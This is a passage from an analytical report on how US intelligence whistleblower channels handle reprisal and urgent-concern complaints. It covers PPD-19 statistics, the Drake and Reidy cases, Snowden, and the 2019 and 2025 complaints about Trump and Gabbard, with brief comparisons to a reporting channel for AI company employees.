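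The case may also have damaged the system. Irvin McCullough of the Government Accountability Project, who is Charles McCullough's son, said that inspectors general had expected the first panel to judge a manager and disliked that it judged an inspector general instead. He thought the case had "tarnished" their view of PPD-19.

### How often claims succeed

The most detailed public figures on reprisal claims come from an unfinished review by the ICIG's office. In October 2016, six inspectors began examining how six intelligence agencies handled these claims. They interviewed officials, collected investigation manuals and counted cases. The office stopped the review in April 2017, but *US Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation*, published by The Daily Beast in 2018, reported the figures from leaked memoranda.

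The agencies' inspectors general received 190 allegations of reprisal from 2010 through 2016. They investigated 61, rejected 57 and upheld one. That case, at the Defense Intelligence Agency, took 742 days. One complaint from 2010 still had no ruling.

| Agency | Allegations | Investigated | Share investigated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIA | 62 | 13 | 21% |
| NSA | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| DIA | 50 | 19 | 38% |
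| Other three agencies | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| Total | 190 | 61 | 32% |

The last two columns for the other three agencies were calculated by subtraction from the totals. They suggest that a claim's chance of being investigated depended heavily on where the employee worked, though the agencies may also have counted allegations differently.

One success in 190 allegations is a misleading rate because inspectors general never investigated most of them. The CIA's office sent 21 of its 62 allegations elsewhere, mainly to officials who handle discrimination complaints, and some of these may have had nothing to do with whistleblowing. A fairer figure is one success in the 58 investigations with a known result, which is still below 2 percent. The period also begins almost three years before PPD-19, so the figures don't measure the directive's effect alone.

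The review's findings also call for caution because one of the six inspectors, a CIA officer known by the alias James Pars, was suing the CIA for reprisal and had not told his superiors. Wayne Stone, the acting head of the ICIG's office, removed him and halted the review the next day. The official explanation was that Pars's involvement had tainted the review, but some former officials of the office believed Stone used this as a pretext to bury inconvenient results. Rob Johnson, a former deputy ICIG, thought one inspector could hardly contaminate a report that relied so much on verifiable numbers. This seems right about the case counts, but it is less convincing about the memorandum's claim that complainants had a "minimal chance" of a timely and complete decision, because, according to one source, Pars wrote the memorandum himself.

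According to a memorandum of the planning meeting, the office's general counsel wanted a quick review affirming that PPD-19 was working, in the hope that the next president would keep it.

Pars alleged that his superior in Afghanistan had taken staff on unnecessary errands through areas under rocket fire, and that after he reported this, she gave him a poor review and the CIA sent him home eight months early. When his lawsuit reached the court in December 2016, the CIA's inspector general still had not decided his reprisal complaint, about 630 days after he filed it. The limit under PPD-19 was 240 days. Without a decision, he could not ask for a review by an external panel.

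### Is a low success rate evidence of bad decisions?

Substantiating only one in 58 reprisal allegations does not by itself show that the investigations were unfair. Someone can report real wrongdoing and also be bad at her job, and an honest investigator may be unable to tell why a manager passed her over for promotion. Other kinds of allegation often fail too. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Intelligence Community Inspector General completed 11 investigations of all kinds and substantiated allegations in two. That rate is much higher, but the sample is tiny and comes from a different period.

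When GAO examined the same six offices in 2020, it found some evidence that they investigated carefully. A supervisor had checked the work in all 28 case files it reviewed on reprisal or misconduct by senior leaders. All 39 investigators it interviewed were confident that their offices' procedures kept bias out. The files are better evidence than the interviews, because investigators can be expected to think well of their own procedures, but a supervisor's signature does not prove that the decision was correct.

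The audit also found substantial weaknesses. Only the CIA's office routinely had outsiders review the quality of its investigations. Three offices did not consistently document that they had notified complainants in reprisal cases, and the ICIG's investigations manual dated from 2014. GAO made 23 recommendations, and the offices agreed with them.

The six offices were often slow to finish investigations. They received 5,794 complaints of all kinds in fiscal years 2017 and 2018 and opened 960 investigations. By August 2019 they had closed 873, taking an average of 113 to 410 days depending on the office. The other 87 had been open for an average of 589 days. Officials said reprisal cases were among the most complicated and often took longer.

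The unfinished ICIG review gives more direct reason to doubt the decisions. Its inspectors found that some offices were unsure what standard of proof applied, and that most manuals covered reprisal only superficially. Johnson recalled cases in which investigators had not interviewed witnesses they should have. Incentives may have played a part, since an inspector general's office earned credit mainly for saving money, and a successful reprisal claim could cost the government back pay and legal fees.

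Defenders of the system can also argue that secrecy makes open litigation impractical. An agency might have to reveal an operation to explain why it moved an officer, or choose between losing the case and exposing a source. This is a serious argument for closed hearings and cleared judges, but a weaker one for having no judge at all, particularly since GAO found in 1996 that almost all the NSA and DIA personnel files it read were unclassified. Pars managed to file his lawsuit under an alias, with a lawyer eligible for a clearance, after the CIA had reviewed the complaint for secrets. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that PPD-19 does not allow anyone to sue.

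The most useful test would be to have independent reviewers decide a random sample of rejected claims again. External panels do something similar, but only for cases the ICIG selects. By December 2016 employees had requested about 18 reviews, and the Ellard panel was the first any ICIG had convened.

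## Why did some intelligence insiders go around the channel, or get punished for using it?

Edward Snowden said he gave secret NSA documents to reporters in 2013 because he could not trust the intelligence agencies to investigate serious wrongdoing or to protect a high-profile whistleblower, according to Truthout's *Pentagon, CIA Instructed to Reinvestigate Whistleblower Cases*, a reprint of a 2015 newspaper report. He has also said he learned from the example of Thomas Drake, an NSA executive whom the government prosecuted after Drake helped with an inspector general's audit.

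### The Trailblazer complaint

In fiscal year 2000 the NSA began Trailblazer, a programme to collect intelligence from the world's digital networks using largely commercial technology. In 2002 four people complained about it to the Defense Department's inspector general. William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis had recently retired from the NSA, and Diane Roark had overseen the agency as a member of the House intelligence committee's staff. They alleged that Trailblazer was wasting money and that the NSA had disregarded a better system called ThinThread. Binney and Loomis had helped develop ThinThread, so they had a stake in the argument but also understood the technology. Drake, who still worked at the NSA, gave the auditors information and documents.

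The auditors worked from April 2003 to May 2004, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General published their report, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems*, in December 2004. The department has blacked out most of the findings in the public version. Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* concludes that the audit supported the complaint. The readable passages fit that conclusion, and some of their evidence comes from people with no stake in ThinThread. A study that the House intelligence committee had commissioned in 2001 found that the NSA was executing Trailblazer poorly. In September 2004 the NSA's own inspector general reported improper increases in contract costs and excessive contractor labour rates.

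The complaint reached an investigator who took it seriously, but the NSA rejected two of the six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. Its director replied that leading experts had assessed the programme and that he was confident in the agency's approach. The inspector general's auditors could ask him to comment again, but they could not make him change it. The NSA eventually abandoned Trailblazer in 2006.

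Many of the people interviewed for the audit asked the auditors not to name them, because they expected reprisal from management. A notice near the front of the report invited others to use the department's hotline and promised that "the identity of each writer and caller is fully protected."

### The searches and the Drake prosecution

In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the NSA had been wiretapping people in the United States without warrants, and the FBI began looking for the newspaper's sources. FBI agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark in July 2007, and Drake's that November. Prosecutors never charged the four who had signed the complaint, but in April 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake on ten counts. Five were under the Espionage Act, a 1917 law that covers mishandling national defence information, and the rest were for obstruction and false statements.

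The Espionage Act counts accused Drake of keeping secret documents, not of giving them to anyone. According to the Project On Government Oversight, most of those counts concerned papers related to his cooperation with the audit. If that is right, an employee who gathers evidence for an inspector general may be creating evidence against herself, because she cannot support a complaint about a secret programme without handling documents about it.

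But after the audit, Drake also went outside the channel and spoke to a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun* about waste at the NSA, though he maintained that he gave her nothing classified. His help with the audit was therefore not the only cause of the government's interest in him. It is hard to say how much each contributed, so the case is weaker evidence about the official channel than its reputation suggests.

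In June 2011, days before the trial, the government dropped all ten counts, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer. The judge sentenced him to probation and community service. By then he had lost his NSA career and spent several years under investigation or indictment, which is probably what other employees remember about the case.

John Crane had been responsible for the treatment of whistleblowers as an assistant inspector general at the Defense Department. He later alleged that senior colleagues had given Drake's identity to the Justice Department, which would explain how the investigators came to Drake. He also said that the inspector general's office had destroyed records that might have helped Drake's defence. In 2016 the Office of Special Counsel considered the allegation about the records serious enough to refer for investigation.

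Crane was in a position to know how his office worked, but he had left after a conflict with the colleagues he accused, and his account remains an allegation. If he is right about the name, the office probably broke its duty of confidentiality. DeVine traces the exception for disclosures to Justice Department officials deciding whether to prosecute to the law governing the ICIG, an office that did not exist at the time, so the exception would not have applied.

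The Trailblazer complaint led to findings, but the process then failed in two ways. The NSA was free to reject the findings, and the people behind the complaint became suspects. An AI company's employees could face the first problem with any regulator that can investigate but not give orders.

### A CIA contractor's warning

John Reidy stayed with official procedures for much longer. Most of what the public knows about his complaint comes from one document he wrote himself, *Appeal to the External Review Panel* (Reidy, 2014), which asked the ICIG to review how the CIA had handled his claim of reprisal. The CIA blacked out many details before the appeal became public, including the names of the people and programmes he complained about.

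Reidy worked at the CIA from January 2005 to January 2009, as a subcontractor to the defence company SAIC. His main job was to identify possible human sources, but his division was short of staff, so he also helped run an existing source and had access to all its operations. He noticed that some sources had stopped communicating without explanation and that intelligence reports conflicted, and he concluded that an adversary had discovered several of the operations. The appeal dates this discovery to 2007, while the newspaper report that Truthout reprinted gives 2006.

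Reidy and his boss told senior managers about the threat. Reidy says he also wrote several cables about it and made at least 25 recommendations for limiting the damage. A separate CIA centre then took control of the operations and, by his account, carried out none of them. He says the centre also insisted on putting the most damaging information in files that very few people could open. Restricting access is a normal precaution when sources are in danger, but it also makes mistakes easier to hide.

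SAIC decided not to renew Reidy's subcontract at the end of 2008. He complained to the CIA's inspector general in 2009 and, when nothing happened, sent the office about 80 emails and 53 documents in March 2010. An investigator replied that the office did not have the time or resources to look into his claims. After he pressed the matter, the office opened an investigation and told him no government official had done anything wrong, though he says nobody interviewed him.

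Reidy himself described the 2010 complaint as mainly about favouritism in awarding contracts. He had raised the compromised operations with his managers and the CIA's counterintelligence staff. The inspector general may have handled the contracting complaint badly, but the appeal does not show that the office received a clear warning about endangered sources in 2010 and ignored it.

### How Reidy reached Congress, and what it cost him

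Reidy wanted to speak to his own congressman, Frank Wolf. The CIA's Office of Congressional Affairs told him he had to go to the House intelligence committee instead, and in late 2010 the office forwarded two of his complaints about contracts. He heard nothing back.

By 2011 the CIA had set up a task force on the lost operations, and Reidy's former boss showed its members the old warnings. According to Reidy, the members said they would omit this material from their report because it suggested that senior managers had known of the danger. Reidy feared that the CIA was about to mislead Congress. He tried to send the committee the original cables and emails, but the Office of Congressional Affairs would not let him. He was told that his complaint was not an urgent concern because the CIA's director had already told the committee about the failures.

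That answer missed his point. The committee might have known that the CIA had lost sources without knowing that staff had predicted the losses. Deliberately withholding a material fact from Congress is itself an urgent concern, so the director's earlier briefing should not have settled the matter. It was also a mistake to let the agency decide which evidence against it Congress would see.

The committee followed up on 9 November 2011, when one of its lawyers called Reidy and told him that he seemed to have taken the steps needed to qualify for whistleblower protection. Reidy, unsure of the procedure, told his managers about the call. They met him the next day and, he says, were visibly upset. He then told the committee that it did not need his testimony, and when its lawyer asked whether anyone had threatened him, he said no. Friday was a public holiday, and on Monday 14 November, the next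 working day, his employer, the contractor ManTech, fired him, citing a conflict of interest over a company he owned.

Nine days later Reidy gave the committee about three hours of sworn testimony. The committee decided that the CIA had more resources to investigate his complaints and left most of the work to it. The committee also explained what its lawyer had meant by protection. Reidy had followed the right procedure for telling Congress secrets, so he had not made an unauthorised disclosure, but as a contractor he had no protection from being fired. People designing a channel for AI employees should notice that "you are protected" can mean that the disclosure is lawful, that the employer may not punish it, or both, and that the person on the phone may not know the difference.

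The CIA's inspector general rejected Reidy's claim of reprisal in September 2012, finding that ManTech had been discussing his dismissal for other reasons before he mentioned the committee. Reidy replied that he had told a ManTech manager about his complaint to Congress much earlier, and that the company had been more lenient with another manager who had his own business and had given him severance pay. These are reasonable points, but neither the public nor Reidy has seen the files containing the evidence that would test them.

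### Two years without a decision

Reidy's next problem was his security clearance. He says that at an interview in August 2013, a CIA security officer asked why he had gone outside the agency and whether he would keep his concerns inside it in future. The officer promised a decision by early September, but none came.

In January 2014 Reidy filed a new reprisal complaint with the ICIG under PPD-19. The ICIG sent it to the CIA on 10 February, and the CIA closed his clearance case the same day without a decision. The CIA said that the contractor hoping to employ him had withdrawn its request. Reidy produced an email in which the contractor said that a government official could no longer support the application. Either way, Reidy could not do his job without a clearance, and because no agency had refused him one, he had nothing to appeal.

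He wrote his appeal in October 2014 in a secure government room, without a lawyer, because the CIA had refused to clear his. The ICIG then sent the case back to the CIA again because the CIA's inspector general had not shown that it had completed the investigation PPD-19 required. Truthout describes a second case that the ICIG sent back at the same time. Michael Helms, a civilian intelligence officer for the Army who had been wounded in Iraq, complained to Congress about medical care for civilians like him. The Army fired him. The Pentagon's inspector general found reprisal in 2010, but the Army ignored the finding, and when Helms filed again, the same office reversed its finding.

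According to the news outlet NTD, Reidy was still waiting for an outcome in 2019. NTD also wrote that his clearance had been revoked, but his own appeal contradicts this.

Reidy got past many of the obstacles that stop other complainants, including the CIA's control of his access to Congress. The decisive failure came when the House committee and then the ICIG sent his case back to the CIA, the agency he was accusing. Both had a sensible reason, because the CIA had the files and the staff, but each time his case was soon back in the chain of command he had gone outside.

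### Was Reidy right about the danger?

The readable parts of Reidy's appeal do not name the CIA system that had failed. In November 2018 Zach Dorfman and Jenna McLaughlin of Yahoo News reported that Iran and China had broken into the internet-based system the CIA used to communicate with its sources. Their report identified Reidy as the contractor who had recognised the weakness years earlier, according to a summary by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents. His case had been public since 2015, but few people had understood its importance.

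Their account relied on eleven anonymous former officials, as ClearanceJobs, a trade publication for people with security clearances, pointed out. The account linked the failure to the arrest of as many as 30 Iranian sources, some of whom Iran executed, and to about 30 deaths in China. According to Axios' *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google* (2018), Iran used Google to find the websites that concealed the system.

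A traitor could also explain some of the losses. The United States suspected Jerry Lee, a former CIA officer, of working for China. But the officials quoted in Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) thought he could not have known the identities of all the sources China caught.

The best independent evidence is the technical work described in Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022). The University of Toronto researchers started with one website that an Iranian source had used and found 884 more through public archives and old scans of the internet. Many had similar code, and some had consecutive network addresses registered to apparently fictitious companies. The researchers had "high confidence" that the CIA had used the sites, and thought that a motivated amateur could have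 mapped the network while it was running. The system stayed in use until 2013, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *How Iranian Informants Were Failed by the CIA*.

There is therefore good evidence that the system was insecure, but claims about how many people died, and how many of those deaths the system caused, come from unnamed officials. Reidy wrote that former colleagues had told him in 2010 that "upwards of 70%" of operations had been compromised, a figure that has been widely repeated. The 2018 press report gave nearly the same number, but it may have drawn on the same source.

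It is also unclear whether acting on Reidy's warnings would have saved these people. He made them before most of the reported losses, which counts heavily in his favour, but his 25 recommendations are still secret. The ClearanceJobs piece describes Reidy as both right and difficult to work with. Both may be true, and investigators need to be able to judge a warning separately from the manners of the person giving it.

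### Snowden and the missing complaint

Snowden knew about Drake's case but could not have learned from Reidy's, which was not yet public. President Obama responded to Snowden by citing PPD-19, but Snowden was right that the directive did not protect a contractor's job.

Accounts differ on whether Edward Snowden tried to use the channel. In written testimony to the European Parliament in 2014, he said he had raised his concerns with more than ten officials and none of them had acted. That year the NSA released one email from April 2013, in which he asked its lawyers about a training course's ranking of executive orders and statutes. The agency said it had found no other written complaint. Records that VICE News obtained in 2016 showed that staff also remembered talking to him in person about training, so the NSA's first account was incomplete. But these records contained no complaint about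 mass surveillance either.

The House intelligence committee's 2016 review found no evidence that Snowden had made any official effort to take his concerns to an oversight official. Snowden mostly describes conversations with colleagues and supervisors, which often leave no record, while the committee was looking for contact with an inspector general or with Congress. Neither side has produced a filing that would have triggered the deadlines in the 1998 Act. He probably never made one, so his case does not show how an inspector general would have treated it.

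### When the overseers have already approved

A channel to Congress is most useful for telling Congress something it does not know, but overseers already knew about the programme in Snowden's best-known disclosure. The NSA was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, though not their content. A secret court had repeatedly approved the collection since 2006, the Justice Department had defended its legality, and the intelligence committees had received briefings on it.

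If Snowden had filed a complaint in early 2013 saying that the bulk collection programme was illegal, the inspector general would have found a series of court orders permitting it and could well have treated the complaint as a policy disagreement, which the 1998 Act excludes. If the complaint had gone further, it would have reached congressional committees that already had the main facts. Yet the objection was serious. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the government relied on did not authorise the programme, and Congress voted to end it the following month.

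He did have one promising subject for an urgent concern complaint. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the DNI, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. A false statement to Congress about a material fact qualifies as an urgent concern. But a complaint to the ICIG would have gone to Clapper, who would have forwarded it to a committee. Wyden, a member of that committee, already knew the answer was wrong and could not say so publicly.

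The channel still had some use for someone in Snowden's position, because a formal complaint would have created a record that sympathetic senators could have used. But Snowden wanted to inform the public, and he could not have done that through the channel. Better protection would have removed one of his reasons for going to the press, but he would still have had this one.

### Would a better channel have prevented the harm?

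Snowden's critics argue that it would not have. The House committee's 2016 review concluded that he had caused tremendous damage to national security and that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy but concerned military and intelligence programmes of interest to foreign adversaries. It also said that he began copying files in bulk in the summer of 2012, soon after a dispute with his managers and about eight months before the Clapper testimony that he later called his breaking point.

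If this chronology is right, the argument is strong. A channel for reporting unlawful surveillance gives nobody a reason to copy files about lawful operations abroad, and someone already set on a large disclosure may not stop because Congress has improved a complaint procedure. The argument from the overseers' approval justifies, at most, disclosing the programmes he had reason to think unlawful.

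The size of the harm is harder to judge. The detailed damage assessments are secret, and they come from the institutions that Snowden embarrassed, including the committee, which had overseen the phone records programme. Barton Gellman, one of the reporters who received the documents, accused the review of factual errors about Snowden's life and career. Even so, releasing so much information about current operations very likely did some damage.

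### Why famous cases give no failure rate

These cases suggest that distrust can push people outside the channel. Snowden cited it as a reason, though people often explain their actions afterward with better reasons than they had at the time. DeVine points out that distrust can also keep people silent. It doesn't always have either effect, since Reidy had at least as much reason for distrust as Snowden and still submitted his appeal to the CIA's censors before it became public.

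Public cases are a poor guide to how often the channel fails, because failures are more likely to become public than successes. Suppose employees make 1,000 complaints and the channel handles 950 of them well. If one in ten failures becomes public but only one in a thousand successes does, newspapers will report five failures and about one success. Readers would think the channel usually fails, when it fails 5 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. A successful complaint about a secret programme usually stays secret, while a prosecution produces court records and an aggrieved complainant may talk to reporters.

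The bias can also run the other way, because some of the channel's failures are never recorded. When an employee sees what happened to Drake and decides to say nothing, the channel has failed, but the case appears in no newspaper or inspector general's statistics. Reidy's complaint almost stayed hidden too. The public learned of it because he wrote an appeal, the CIA released a censored copy, and a newspaper obtained it. Nobody outside the government could see what he had probably been warning about until three years later, when eleven former officials discussed secrets with reporters without authorisation.

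## What happens when the complaint is about those in charge?

Drake and Reidy ran into trouble with managers some way above them. In two later cases, an intelligence employee complained about someone at the very top. The August 2019 complaint was about President Trump, and the May 2025 complaint was about Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI. Lawmakers eventually read both complaints, but the only ones known to have read the second are the Gang of Eight (the party leaders of both chambers of Congress and the senior members of both parties on the two intelligence committees).

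| Step | Complaint about Trump | Complaint about Gabbard |
|---|---|---|
| Employee files | 12 August 2019 | Mid-April 2025, completed 21 May |
| ICIG decides | 26 August: urgent and apparently credible | 4 June: urgent if true, credibility unclear; 9 June: one allegation apparently not credible |
| Obstacle | Justice Department opinion that it was not urgent | No security guidance from the DNI |
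| Committees learn it exists | 9 September, from the ICIG | November 2025, from the complainant's lawyer |
| First lawmakers read it | 25 September 2019 | 2 February 2026 |
| Days from complete filing to first reading | 44 | 257 |

### The complaint about the Ukraine call

On 25 July 2019 Trump spoke by phone with Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. On 12 August an intelligence employee complained to the ICIG, Michael Atkinson, that Trump was using his office to get a foreign country to interfere in the 2020 US election. The complainant had not heard the call and relied largely on what other officials had said about it. Atkinson decided that the complaint was an urgent concern and appeared credible. On 26 August, at the end of his 14-day review period, he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI.

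Maguire had seven days to forward the complaint to the intelligence committees. He later testified that he thought executive privilege, the President's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress, might cover the call. His office consulted the White House's lawyers and then the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which in 1996 had objected to direct disclosures to Congress. On 3 September the Office advised that Maguire did not have to forward the complaint.

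The Office's argument depended on the definition of an urgent concern. Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) gives the wording then in force, which required a problem with "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" within the DNI's responsibility and authority. The Office reasoned that a President's diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity and that the President is not a member of the intelligence community.

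Atkinson had pointed out that the DNI oversees intelligence work on foreign interference in elections, so a request for such interference fell within the DNI's area. The Office replied that gathering intelligence about wrongdoing does not make the wrongdoing itself an intelligence activity. Otherwise, any crime that an intelligence officer happened to hear about could become an urgent concern. It thought an allegation of crime should go to prosecutors. Justice Department prosecutors reviewed the matter and found no violation of campaign finance law.

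This is a quite reasonable reading of "intelligence activity". The reference to the DNI's authority is a weaker basis for keeping a complaint from Congress, since it applied only because the complainant happened to file with the ICIG. The Congressional Research Service notes that only the law governing the ICIG contained those words. Someone who took the same allegation to the CIA's inspector general would have avoided that part of the argument, though not the part about diplomatic calls.

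The more important question was who should decide whether a complaint was an urgent concern. The statute required the DNI to forward what the ICIG sent him and did not mention a second legal review. The Office argued that this duty applied only to complaints that really were urgent concerns, which let the executive branch's lawyers check the inspector general's decision. In this case those lawyers also had a conflict of interest, because the complaint named Attorney General William Barr, the head of their department. In October nearly 70 inspectors general asked the Office to withdraw or change its opinion because they feared it would discourage whistleblowers and let agencies overrule their inspectors general.

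### How Congress obtained the 2019 complaint

On 9 September Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that the complaint existed, but he did not send it to them or describe what was in it. Adam Schiff, the chairman of the House committee, subpoenaed it four days later, and newspapers soon reported that it concerned Trump and Ukraine. On 24 September the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, announced an impeachment inquiry, and the Senate unanimously called for the complaint's release. The next day the White House published its record of the call and let the committees read the complaint. The House committee published it on 26 September.

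Atkinson's letter mattered because Congress learned from it what to ask for. Political pressure then got the complaint to Congress. The opposition controlled the House, and reporters could explain the allegation in a sentence. A complaint about waste in an obscure satellite programme would probably have had neither advantage.

The House impeached Trump in December 2019, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

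### What happened to the complainant and Atkinson

On the day the House committee published the complaint, *The New York Times* reported that its author was a CIA officer who had worked at the White House. Conservative websites published a name that autumn, and Trump reposted it in December. During the impeachment trial, Chief Justice John Roberts refused to read a question from Senator Rand Paul that contained the name, so Paul later said it on the Senate floor. The complainant's lawyers did not confirm the name. An inspector general's duty of confidentiality did not apply to the newspaper, the websites or the politicians, and a false identification could have endangered someone who had never complained.

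On 3 April 2020 Trump told the intelligence committees that he would remove Atkinson in 30 days because he no longer had full confidence in him. The law required 30 days' notice to give Congress time to object, but Trump put Atkinson on leave immediately. The next day he told reporters that Atkinson had done a "terrible job" and had taken a fake report to Congress. Atkinson said it was hard not to think that he had lost the President's confidence by doing his legal duty.

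### The sole-authority amendment

In December 2022, Congress removed the words about the DNI's authority from the definition of an urgent concern and gave the inspector general "sole authority to determine" whether a complaint qualifies. With these two changes, Congress in effect rejected the Justice Department's position on who decides.

A complaint about a presidential call could still fail today, because the reported problem must relate to an intelligence activity. But the inspector general would decide whether it does, and a DNI could no longer rely on a contrary Justice Department opinion without ignoring the statute. Government lawyers might still argue that the Constitution lets the President overrule an inspector general on the release of secrets, because the 1998 dispute over that power remains unsettled.

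### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The next complaint of this kind reached the ICIG's office in mid-April 2025. Whistleblower Aid, whose lawyers represent the complainant, describes the first version as one page that deliberately left out the most restricted material. The complainant did not know who in the office would read it. At the investigators' request, the complainant then supplied classified evidence and completed the submission on 21 May.

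Between those dates, on 9 May, Gabbard placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the ICIG's office, where he continued to report to her. Her press secretary said that Kirk was part of a transition team and had found the office highly politicised. No public evidence shows that he handled the complaint. But someone with a complaint about the DNI would have good reason to hesitate if one of the DNI's advisers worked in the office receiving it.

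The complaint alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report "for political purposes", and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, also for political reasons. Associated Press' *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026) describes the lawyers as Gabbard's own, while Christopher Fox, the current ICIG, referred only to the general counsel of the "responsible" intelligence organisation. If the news agency is right, the lawyers who later handled the request for guidance worked in the office that the complaint accused.

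News outlets citing anonymous sources reported that the NSA had intercepted a call between two foreign nationals who mentioned someone close to Trump. They also reported that Gabbard told the White House about the intercept and blocked the NSA from sharing it with other agencies. The Associated Press could not immediately confirm this, and Gabbard denies any wrongdoing.

On 4 June, Tamara Johnson, a career official who was then the acting ICIG, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not tell whether they appeared credible. Five days later, after receiving new evidence, she decided that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the second. Neither decision took away the complainant's right to go to the committees.

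The complainant's lawyers say nobody told their client about the second decision, and they learned of it only from a letter Fox sent to Congress in February 2026. If so, the ICIG's office seems to have broken its duty to report each action to the complainant within three days.

### Did Gabbard hold it back?

On 6 June 2025 the complainant asked for the DNI's security guidance on contacting the committees. Fox's office says it asked Gabbard's acting general counsel for the guidance that day and at least monthly afterwards. The answer came 238 days later, on 30 January 2026.

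Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, accused Gabbard's office of trying to "bury" the complaint. He argued that the law required her to send it within 21 days (Newsday, 2026). Gabbard replied that the 21-day limit applies only to complaints that the inspector general finds both urgent and apparently credible (Reuters, *Gabbard Rejects Claims She Withheld Whistleblower Complaint from Congress*, 2026). She is right about this, and because Johnson never found the complaint credible, the duty to forward it within seven days did not arise.

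But Gabbard did owe the complainant security guidance, which the law requires even when a complaint does not appear credible. Her office's general counsel, Jack Dever, argued that the law sets no deadline for giving it. The complainant's lawyers conceded that he might be technically right, but thought no reasonable person would read the law as allowing an unlimited delay.

Gabbard says she did not know the guidance was outstanding. She said she had heard about the complaint in June and believed the matter had ended when Johnson found it not credible. Fox's letter gives her some support. He wrote that when he raised the guidance with her on 4 December, she told him that Dever's predecessor "had never informed her" it was outstanding, according to Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* (2026). The letter is good evidence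 of what she told Fox, but it doesn't independently establish what she knew. Fox had also been her senior adviser before he became ICIG in October 2025.

Her office knew, even if she did not. Fox's own letter records months of requests to her lawyers. Whistleblower Aid also wrote to her through the ICIG on 21 November, almost two weeks before the meeting.

CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) gives the fullest published account of Fox's reasons for the delay, which include complex classification, a 43-day government shutdown and changes in leadership. Lawyers in Gabbard's office needed special clearance to read the complaint, and Dever could not see it until 1 December. These obstacles were real, but the request was already 117 days old when the shutdown began on 1 October, and an office that takes six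 months to clear a lawyer to read a complaint is not treating it as urgent.

Gabbard says she took "immediate action" after the December meeting, but that action took another 57 days. Dever told Fox the guidance had to wait while the White House Counsel considered whether to claim executive privilege. Gabbard could fairly answer that she could not waive the President's privilege. Her second explanation is therefore better than her first, but it means the President's lawyers reviewed a complaint that reportedly involved someone close to him before Congress could see it.

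The ICIG's office also bears some responsibility. It spent six months asking the DNI's lawyers for an answer and apparently did not ask Gabbard herself. It could also have told Congress, because the 2010 law that created the ICIG has a procedure for reporting some disagreements with the DNI to the committees. Yet the committees' members learned of the complaint only when the complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, wrote to them in November, according to Newser's *After 8 Months, Complaint About Gabbard Still Sits in Safe*. This seems inconsistent with Warner's statement that the Gang of Eight had negotiated with Gabbard for six months.

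### What Congress has seen

Fox hand-delivered the complaint to Congress on the evening of 2 February 2026, the day news of it became public. Members of the Gang of Eight and some of their staff could read it only on a "read-and-return" basis, meaning they had to give it back and could not take notes. They also received Johnson's two decisions. Warner complained that the document was heavily redacted.

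There was a case for such strict conditions. Fox called the underlying intelligence the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern, and said the agency that produced it would normally share it with the Gang of Eight only in oral briefings. He knew of one earlier complaint, in 2020, that had to be delivered by hand. The 1998 negotiators had worried that whistleblowers would spread such closely held intelligence to more people.

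Dever argued that delivery to the Gang of Eight had satisfied the requirements for notifying Congress. The complainant's lawyers disagreed, because their client still had no instructions for meeting the intelligence committees. The statute gives the complainant a right to contact those committees, and most of their members are not in the Gang of Eight. Reading a redacted document also doesn't let members question the person who wrote it.

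Gabbard had told the ICIG how to show the document to a few lawmakers, but she had not told the complainant how to speak to the committees. She could therefore say that she had provided security guidance, while her critics said that she had not.

When Bakaj offered to brief lawmakers anyway, Dever's office warned that he or his client could face criminal charges if they mishandled classified information. The complainant's lawyers asked for guidance by 13 February and threatened to sue. They would have had to persuade a court that the statute's bar on judicial review does not cover a failure to act.

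The lawmakers who read the complaint divided by party. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Rick Crawford, the Republicans who chair the two committees, agreed with Johnson that it was not credible and called it an attack on Gabbard or the administration. Bakaj replied that nobody could fairly reach that conclusion from such a heavily redacted document. The chairmen's opposition matters because the majority party controls the committees' investigations and subpoenas. The 2019 complaint, by contrast, had the support of a committee chairman.

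On 24 February Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote to Gabbard that the complainant still had no guidance. Their letter (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) also said that Gang of Eight members had asked for the underlying intelligence report and that Gabbard's office, citing executive privilege, had refused to provide it unredacted. They called the refusal unprecedented and asked whether the President had claimed the privilege. Press reports had said that the intercepted conversation concerned Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. Warner and Himes could not confirm this, but argued that, if it was true, the privilege could not apply because Kushner was not a senior official in the administration.

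No published account appears to show that, by late October 2026, the full committees had received the complaint or the complainant had received guidance. Gabbard left office in June, and Jay Clayton became DNI in August after Bill Pulte served as acting DNI (Palmer, 2026, *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*). The duty to give guidance belongs to the office, so Clayton could now provide it without judging a complaint about himself.

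### How much should a complainant have to know?

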